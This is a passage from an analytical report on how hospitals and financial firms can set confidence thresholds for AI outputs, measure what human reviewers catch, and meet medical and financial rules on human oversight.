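The chance that the system settles the next case wrongly is then at most α, on average. If the new case comes from the same source as the n held-out ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. So if the system would settle at most a share α of all n + 1 wrongly, the chance that the new case is one of them is at most α. The formula adds 1 to k, as if the system were wrong about the new case, because nobody knows yet whether it is right.

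The 1,000 X-rays in the invented table can serve as held-out cases, with α set at one in 280, or 0.36%. At a threshold of 95%, the system settles 8 cases wrongly, and 9/1,001 is 0.9%, which is above α. At 99% it settles 2 wrongly, and 3/1,001 is 0.3%, so this threshold passes.

But the guarantee limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the system hands to a person. Among the 400 cases it settles, 2 errors give a selective error of 0.5%, which is above the limit. This version of the method can't bound selective error directly, because it relies on errors falling whenever the threshold rises, and selective error sometimes goes up. The hospital could instead fix the threshold and test it on fresh cases. If the test found two errors, it would need about 1,760 settled cases to show with 95% confidence that selective error is below 0.36%. At 40% coverage, the hospital would have to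 collect about 4,400 X-rays.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If many hospitals each set a threshold from their own held-out cases, they would stay within α on average, but a hospital whose held-out cases were unusually easy could set its threshold too low and exceed the limit for as long as it used that threshold.

The guarantee fails if new cases stop resembling the held-out cases. A hospital may buy a different scanner or start taking patients from a specialist clinic. An investment firm may set its threshold on filings from a quiet year and then use the system in a banking crisis, when companies report unusual losses in unfamiliar terms. The formula cannot detect such changes because it uses only the held-out cases.

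### Rare groups of patients

A guarantee about the average error rate does not protect a small group. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have had a lung removed, and that the system decides 36 of their cases wrongly and makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.36%, but the risk for a patient in this group is 36%.

The hospital can protect a group by setting a separate threshold from held-out cases of that group alone. It needs at least 279 such cases, because even with no errors, 1/(n + 1) is more than one in 280 for any smaller n. If the hospital has fewer cases, no threshold qualifies, and radiologists should keep reading the group's images. Separate thresholds work for groups that staff can identify before the reading, such as children or patients with an earlier operation.

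A dangerous disease is harder to handle because nobody knows in advance who has it. The hospital can instead collect images of confirmed cases and let the system clear a new X-ray only if its score for that disease is lower than the scores of nearly all of them. If the system may miss at most 5% of such patients on average, 19 confirmed cases are enough, provided it would clear none of them. The hospital would need 59 to be 95% confident that the system misses no more than 5%. Using a separate threshold for each disease also sends more cases to people. If the system must rule out 20 diseases and each rule wrongly holds back a different 2% of healthy patients, 40% of healthy patients will go to a radiologist.

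### Declining part of a financial summary

An AI system that writes a financial memo can decline a single claim or the whole memo. If it declines 2% of claims independently, only 36% of 50-claim memos will be complete. A firm that sends every incomplete memo to an analyst would then need people to finish the other 64%. For 90% of memos to be complete, the system could decline no more than about one claim in 475.

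A firm could hold back a memo only if an essential claim is in doubt, such as the quarter's profit, without which the memo is hardly usable. If the system cannot confirm a figure that few readers need, such as the number of stores, the memo can say so and link to the page of the filing where the figure should be. The wording has to be exact, because a false "not disclosed", such as those in Codex's memos, tells readers that the company left the figure out when the system only failed to find it.

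The threshold should reflect the cost of a gap. If declining costs c points instead of zero, the answering rule becomes

q > (λ − c) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 19, the threshold is 95% if a gap carries no penalty, and 90% if the penalty equals the value of a correct claim. Delay is also a drawback, because a memo that waits overnight for an analyst may reach investors after the share price has reacted to the results.

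### Declining a trade

A threshold of 95% would stop almost all stock picking, because hardly any forecast of a share price deserves that much confidence. Trading can be worthwhile at much lower odds. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, a chance of gain slightly above 50% is enough to cover a small trading cost. An agent should therefore decline when it is unsure of something it could normally know, such as which company the customer means, whether a figure in the filing is for the quarter or the year, or whether the order fits the client's limits. An uncertain outcome is not enough reason to decline.

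The cost of declining depends on whether the client already owns the share. If the agent declines to buy, the client keeps the cash but may miss a gain, whereas if it declines to sell, the client bears any further fall in the price. Suppose a client has told an agent to sell if a company cuts its dividend, and the company's announcement is ambiguous. Suppose also that a correct sale saves $100 and a mistaken one costs $400 in tax and fees, so λ is 4. If the client could answer at once and for free, the agent should sell only if it is more than 80% sure that the dividend has been cut. If waiting until morning costs an average of $50, then c is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 70%.

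A price can also move between the agent's question and the client's reply. A client who approves a purchase at $40 in the evening has not necessarily agreed to pay $46 the next morning, so the request should include a price limit and an expiry time. The firm and the client have to agree beforehand what the agent will do if nobody replies. For a new purchase, the safe default is usually to do nothing. For a holding bought with borrowed money, doing nothing could lose the client more than they put in, so a better default may be to sell enough to repay the loan.

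## What human reviewers catch and miss

The harm from removing a reviewer depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which the earlier cost examples assumed to be 70%. To measure this share, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they plant some in a report or show readers AI suggestions that are deliberately wrong.

### Errors planted in reports

Radiologists do fairly well when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, other radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds and cost $0.42 per report, while GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03.

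Readers can miss more when a report contains many errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked the errors in a set of reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they marked an average of 4.2, which suggests that they missed at least one in six. They also judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A reviewer who agrees with the radiologists might notice such an error and not correct it.

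In daily work, reviewers have less time, and most drafts contain no errors. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review an average of more than 100 reports a day.

### Readers shown wrong AI suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test in which nine readers each viewed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery,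 where there was none.

| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly: correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI mark rated as clear: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

The mammography readers caught 20%, 25% and 46% of wrong suggestions, all far below 70%. But the study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the simulated system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The catch rate in a clinic could be higher because more is at stake, or lower because errors are rarer and readers expect them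 less. In the aneurysm test, each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the very experienced readers' resistance may be partly due to chance.

Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers viewed 60 exams with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and the test set contained an unusual number of errors. But if the effect carries over to written drafts, a radiologist who edits a draft report that omits a tumour may be less likely to find the tumour than one who writes the report from scratch.

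A language model can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with a model's advice. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%. Better explanations lowered by 21% the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion, but raised by 71% the odds that they would accept a wrong one. In one case, a model persuasively explained why a solitary fibrous tumour was a sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Greater expertise nearly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. The two setups differed in both model and input, so the study can't isolate the effect of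 accuracy on readers' trust.

Warning doctors about AI errors may not be enough to keep those errors from affecting their reasoning. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

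### Faster reports and better reports

To decide whether it can drop its reviewers, a hospital needs to know how uncorrected AI drafts compare with drafts that a radiologist has corrected. Most studies of AI drafts don't test this. They measure how much the drafts help radiologists, by comparing radiologists' work with and without them.

The largest study in live use is *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at Northwestern Medicine reported using AI drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they had the tool. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. Other radiologists then graded 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The hospital later corrected 17 of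 the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

This is good evidence on speed, though the study was not randomised. The evidence on quality is weaker, because 400 reports in each group are too few to reveal a small rise in rare errors, and errors are corrected only if somebody notices them. The researchers also did not count how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed, so equal quality could mean that the drafts were good enough to sign unread or that the radiologists carefully corrected bad ones. The radiologists did change a lot of text. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* calls the drafts "95% complete", but the median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were probably stylistic.

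In a separate part of the study, software searched the draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Clinicians did not see its alerts. The radiologists' reports contained 33 such cases, and the software had flagged 24 of them. The drafts for the other nine reported no significant collapse, so a hospital that released them unread would have missed those cases. The radiologists had called eight of these nine cases small, suspected or uncertain. People also missed cases. One patient with a large collapsed lung went home after someone overlooked it in a preliminary reading, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

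MedImaging International's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) describes a study in which five radiologists reported 758 chest X-rays with and without generated drafts. The drafts came from AIRead, the model later tested in Seoul, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with the drafts, but the radiologists read the same images twice, so practice could explain part of the drop.

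| Measure, on a subset of 258 X-rays | Range among the five readers, without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Specificity | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The weakest reader's sensitivity rose by at least 17 points, but the reader with the best specificity lost at least six points. The readers' results became more alike, probably because they all relied on the same drafts. A second reader is less useful when both readers follow the same draft, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The study measured speed and overall accuracy, but the published figures don't show how often a reader corrected a wrong draft.

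In another trial led by Eun Kyoung Hong, AI drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, and radiologists accepted more of them as the trial went on, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were reliable, or they may have stopped reading them so closely, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

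*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* counts both the diagnoses that a model's advice corrected and those it made worse. Radiologists wrote the conclusions of brain MRI reports with and without advice from the model DeepSeek-R1, and the advice changed whether the diagnosis was right in 128 of 500 cases. It corrected 104 wrong diagnoses and made 24 right ones wrong, so accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%. To judge whether the radiologists were still needed, a hospital would also have to know how many of the model's errors they rejected.

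### Why reviewers check selectively

Comparable experiments on analysts, auditors or financial advisers who check AI-written text seem to be scarce. The nearest evidence is the field research on accountants by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, mentioned earlier. Senior accountants concentrated on the bookkeeping entries that their software marked as low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept even those entries, according to Stanford's business school. In a survey of accountants cited by CFO Dive, 62% were concerned about errors and inaccuracy. These results are only a rough guide to how well an analyst would check a memo, because a bookkeeping entry is short and has a confidence score.

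When time is short, it is sensible to check selectively. At five minutes per claim, an analyst with half an hour can check 6 of a memo's 50 claims. If one claim is wrong and the analyst chooses at random, the chance of finding it is 12%. If software first marks ten doubtful claims, and those include the wrong one 80% of the time, checking six of the ten at random raises the chance to 48%.

Without such marks, the analyst has to guess where the errors are. Profit and revenue are among the easiest figures for a model to copy correctly, so an analyst who starts with these obvious choices is less likely to find an error. Luo and colleagues examined Anthropic's reference agents for financial firms and found no systematic check of claims against the source documents, so the analyst who signs a draft is the only safeguard against a wrong claim.

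Automation bias also grows with the effort needed to check an answer, according to research summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A radiologist can check a spot that software has marked on a scan by looking at it, but to check a draft that reads "no fracture", they have to search every bone in the image, which is as much work as reading the scan from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps doctors more with finding lesions than with diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

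### Three review schemes compared

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm publishes 10,000 memos a year, about 40 per working day, and 1% contain a harmful error. Reviewing a memo costs $50, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful errors in the memos they read. Under sampled review, an analyst reads a random 5% of memos before publication. Under review of flagged cases, software sends 5% of memos to an analyst, including 60 of the 100 memos with harmful errors.

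The last column of the table gives the average time until a reviewer first catches a new fault, assuming that a model update adds the fault to 2% of memos and that the software can't recognise it.

| Scheme | Reviews per year | Cost | Harmful errors caught, out of 100 | Time to catch a new fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-output approval | 10,000 | $500,000 | 70 | 2 working days |
| Sampled review | 500 | $25,000 | 3.5 | 36 working days |
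| Review of flagged cases | 500 | $25,000 | 42 | 40 working days |

Reviewing flagged cases catches twelve times as many errors as reviewing a random sample of the same size. Approving every output individually catches 28 more errors than reviewing flagged cases, but costs an extra $475,000, or about $17,000 for each additional error. That is worth paying if an error does $20,000 of harm, as in the earlier cost example, but not if it does $10,000.

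If having to read everything made reviewers less careful and their catch rate fell to 40%, per-output approval would stop fewer errors than review of flagged cases and cost 20 times as much. A reviewer of flagged memos has more reason to stay alert, because 12% of them are faulty, compared with 1% of all memos. But the higher share of faulty cases may also change how readily a reviewer reports an error. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this can happen to radiologists without their noticing when software sorts exams by risk.

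Under both cheaper schemes, the firm will have published about 30 affected memos by the time a reviewer catches a new fault. When the reviewer checks only flagged memos, they find the fault only by accident, in a memo that the software flagged for another reason. If the software tends not to flag the kind of memo that contains the fault, the fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

Reviewing a sample of memos stops very few errors, but it lets a firm estimate how many there are. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss some of the errors in the sample. They would find an average of 3.5 of the five faulty memos expected there, so the firm would estimate an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 1%. A firm can combine sampling with review of flagged memos by also checking a small random sample of the unflagged ones, which shows what the software overlooks.

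### Loss of skill

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall over time if the reviewer gets less practice working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

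The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients, a seasonal change or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used it and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting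 rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a small rise. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, where a loss of attention might show first. Neither study involved written reports, so the effect of AI drafts on radiologists' or analysts' skills remains unknown.

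Even a modest loss of skill would matter at a hospital where radiologists read only the doubtful cases. They would have to read the hardest images with less everyday practice, and to read every image whenever the system was out of service.

### False assurance and better review

Critics of human review argue that a weak reviewer can be worse than none. Patients and investors take a signature to mean that somebody has checked the report, so they may be less careful than they would be with one marked as unreviewed. The signature can also shift the blame for a machine's error to a person who had little chance of finding it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, supports part of this argument, warning that automation bias can weaken image readers' ability to oversee AI tools.

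Reviewers can also be falsely reassured. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing an AI result, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

In some tasks, a person may even make the result worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of its good advice. This result is a serious argument against routine human approval, although the written cases already contained the facts that a doctor would normally have to gather from the patient.

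Defenders of review reply that these results come from poorly designed review, and they can cite MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of having two radiologists read every exam. Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44% and that cancers were no more likely to be diagnosed between screening rounds. MASAI shows that people and software can work well together on a narrow task, but it did not test generated reports.

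A hospital can have radiologists record their own findings before they see the draft, so that it cannot influence their first reading of the image. But this loses much of the time saved, and saving time may be why the hospital bought the software. Less time-consuming changes, which Thomas Dratsch suggested to RSNA, include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for the decision. Longer explanations are riskier, because in Song's study they also made wrong advice more convincing.

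Whichever design a hospital or firm chooses, it can test how well the design works by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. With 60 planted errors, it can measure a catch rate near 70% to within about 12 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, including omissions, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss before the report reaches a doctor or an investor.

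## What financial and medical rules require

Where the law requires a qualified person's approval, a hospital or firm must keep its reviewers even if they catch too few errors to justify their cost. Financial rules seldom require such approval. Most hold the firm responsible for the result and let it decide how people are involved. Medical rules come closer to requiring it, because regulators permit each product only for a stated use, and for most image-reading software that use includes a doctor.

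### US banks

From 2011, American banks tested their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

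The new guidance in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit score but hardly a prose memo. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

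This gap is not a ban, and in June 2026 supervisors were gathering information about banks' AI rather than restricting particular uses, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October supervisors were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems.

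The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also found in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services that regulators mostly applied existing laws, guidance and examinations to AI. Oversight was weakest at the agency for credit unions, which had limited model-risk guidance and no power to examine the technology companies that credit unions buy from.

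On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and says it mostly lists what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework covers both review before an output is used and active monitoring by someone able to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the degree of human involvement may depend on the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, the system's autonomy and the volume of work.

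The framework sorts uses by what they can do rather than how advanced the technology is. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest of the four tiers covers tools under human control with no exposed customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. An AI that drafts memos from public filings for a bank's own analysts would fall in or near the lowest tier, and one that trades clients' money would fall in the highest.

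The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output, and that approving outputs in high volume may undermine the review. This is consistent with the evidence that hurried reviewers check selectively. A signature alone would therefore not satisfy an examiner who follows the framework closely. The OCC prepared its own document with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it.

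### US advisers and brokers

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said that advice must rest on a reasonable understanding of the client's goals, and that a client cannot waive the duty altogether. The advice doesn't have to come from a person. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff accepted robo-advisers, which use software to manage portfolios with little human contact, and applied the same duty to them. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025.

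The SEC has penalised firms for errors that their software made without anyone approving each step. Betterment, a robo-adviser, paid $9 million in 2023 to settle charges over a service that sold losing investments to reduce clients' tax. The SEC found that Betterment had described the service misleadingly and that two coding errors had stopped it from working for some clients. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty under the SEC's market access rule of 2010. That rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block excessive or mistaken orders, but it does not require a person to approve each order.

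A broker has fewer duties to customers who make their own decisions. Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or strategy. If a customer's AI agent chooses the stock and the broker only executes the order, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. Robinhood's terms, which exclude any duty to supervise agents, are consistent with this argument. The argument is weaker if the broker supplies or promotes the strategy the agent follows.

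The clearest requirement for human approval in US finance is in Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers. The rule divides written communications into three types. The table describes the rule as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Type | Who receives it | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified supervisor must approve it before use, with some exceptions |
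| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm must supervise and review it, but need not approve each item first |
| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as banks and funds | The firm needs suitable review procedures and can do without prior approval |

If a broker wanted to send its retail customers the Home Depot memo from Luo and colleagues' study, a supervisor would almost certainly have to approve it, because the memo gives a "constructive" investment view. A plain summary of the same results might qualify for an exception if it made no recommendation and didn't promote the broker's products. The broker could send the memo itself to pension funds without approving each copy.

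This rule was easier to apply when writing to each customer separately took a lot of work. A model can now write a separate memo for each of 10,000 customers, and each memo might count as correspondence with one person. Under FINRA's guidance, the type of communication depends on the nature of the message and the number of recipients, so a firm that sent 10,000 nearly identical memos could not safely treat each one as correspondence. In June 2024 FINRA confirmed that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its December 2025 oversight report listed agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk, but did not ban them.

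A publisher that is not a broker has more freedom. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court decided that a genuine publisher of impersonal investment newsletters was not an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. A company could therefore publish AI memos to the general public without owing each reader a fiduciary duty, although securities fraud laws would still apply. The company's position would change if it tailored the memos to a reader's savings and plans.

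### The UK, the EU and Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA for a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers to serious harm, and asked it for practical guidance by the end of the year. The committee was concerned that managers did not know how much assurance about an AI system the FCA would expect of them.

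EU law is more explicit about automated advice. Under a 2017 regulation that supplements the main EU law on investment services, a firm must assess whether its advice and trading decisions suit the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority likewise said that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Neither text requires a person to approve each recommendation.

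The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The requirements on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls for AI systems apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The controls, which include testing and human oversight, should be proportionate to the risk. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

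According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), MAS considers basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential data, enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. This applies only where poor performance is unlikely to have a material effect on the firm, its customers or others. A summary of a company's accounts that clients use to invest would not meet that condition, so the same summarising software could need very different controls depending on who reads the output.

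None of these regulators has a general ban on unsupervised summaries or investment advice. Firms in all three places can stop approving each output if they can defend the results, but an American broker must still individually approve much of what it sends to retail customers.

### How the FDA permits a use

In US law, software that analyses a medical image for diagnosis is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses images. The manufacturer has to state the software's intended use (what it does, for which patients and who acts on the output) and support that use with evidence.

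Most devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A company with a clearance for software that helps radiologists would need a new submission to market it for use without a radiologist, because that would be a major change in intended use. If no suitable earlier product exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new class of device, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

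The FDA has already cleared a product that drafts a report. On 30 July 2026 DeepHealth (2026) announced the clearance of its breast ultrasound software, which finds and describes suspicious lesions and produces a report with key findings and impressions. The radiologist controls the final assessment. The company doesn't say whether a language model writes the text or software fills in a template. This matters because a language model could refer to an earlier exam that never happened, which can't occur with a template. Discoveries in Health Policy's *How Far Away are AI-Generated Pathology Reports* (2026) gives the clearance number as K260303.

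DeepHealth tested the software with 16 radiologists and reports an 8% improvement in sensitivity for breast cancer and a 37% cut in interpretation time. It also claims over 98% accuracy in locating lesions. The first two results are for radiologists working with the software, and the third covers only one step in producing the report. The announcement gives no error rate for uncorrected reports.

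Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts reports, is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the company announced that the FDA had given it a breakthrough designation, which offers developers of promising devices for life-threatening or severely disabling conditions more advice and a faster review (Aidoc, 2026). The designation is not a clearance, and Aidoc states that First Read is for investigational use only. The designation applies to four life-threatening findings, although the software analyses chest X-rays more broadly. Aidoc cites automation bias as a known risk and intends clinicians to keep final approval.

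The FDA still offers little advice specific to generative devices. An FDA advisory committee discussed them in November 2024, and in January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices generally. The draft covers a product from its design to its performance after release. A developer that wanted to sell software that writes reports unsupervised would have to agree with the FDA on how to test the text, including how to check for omissions.

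### Who may read an image

Even when the FDA has cleared an AI tool, a hospital may still need a doctor, because US states decide who may practise medicine, which normally includes diagnosis, and they license people, not software. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all records created with it. Under a California law in force since January 2025, clinical messages that generative AI writes for patients can go out without being read and reviewed by a licensed provider only if they carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person.

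Federal mammography rules are stricter. They require a qualified, licensed physician to interpret each mammogram, and the written report must name that physician. However accurate the AI was, an American clinic therefore could not adopt the arrangement that Vara offers in Europe, in which some exams are never read by a radiologist, unless the rules changed.

Payment can also be an obstacle, because insurers usually pay a doctor for interpreting an image. A hospital that used AI to read chest X-rays without a doctor could lose that fee, even if it saved radiologists' time. Retinal screening became easier to finance in 2021, when the American Medical Association introduced a billing code for eye photographs that software analyses and reports on automatically.

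A 2013 European directive on radiation safety also requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including X-rays and CT scans. That responsibility includes clinical evaluation of the result. Since 2022, ChestLink has nevertheless had European certification to clear normal X-rays. A hospital that uses it still needs a practitioner to take responsibility for the exams, even if that person never opens them.

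### European device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the class depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

| Class | Harm that a decision based on the software could cause |
|---|---|
| IIa | Less serious than the harms below |
| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or an operation |
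| III | Death or irreversible deterioration in health |

Many cancer software products, including ChestLink, are in class IIb rather than class III. Although a missed cancer can be fatal, EU guidance also considers how urgent the patient's condition is and how directly the software determines what happens next. Before a manufacturer can sell a class IIb device, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, must audit the manufacturer's quality system and assess technical documents for representative products. The manufacturer must also update its safety report at least once a year.

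Software in class IIb is not necessarily allowed to work unsupervised, because software that only assists a radiologist can be in the same class as software that clears exams alone. As in the United States, permission depends on the intended purpose that the manufacturer states and supports with evidence. A hospital should check the instructions for use, which will specify whether a doctor has to read the image.

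### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Of the three tasks, only reading medical images clearly qualifies. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Its separate list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' credit and pricing life and health insurance, but not summarising company accounts, giving investment advice or trading.

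Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

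Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve every output of a medical device. The Act's drafters could have imposed that duty, since the same article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A hospital could therefore argue that monitoring satisfies Article 14 for a classifier that clears normal X-rays. The argument would be weaker for a system that writes full reports, because a person who monitors only averages and alarms can't practically disregard a wrong sentence.

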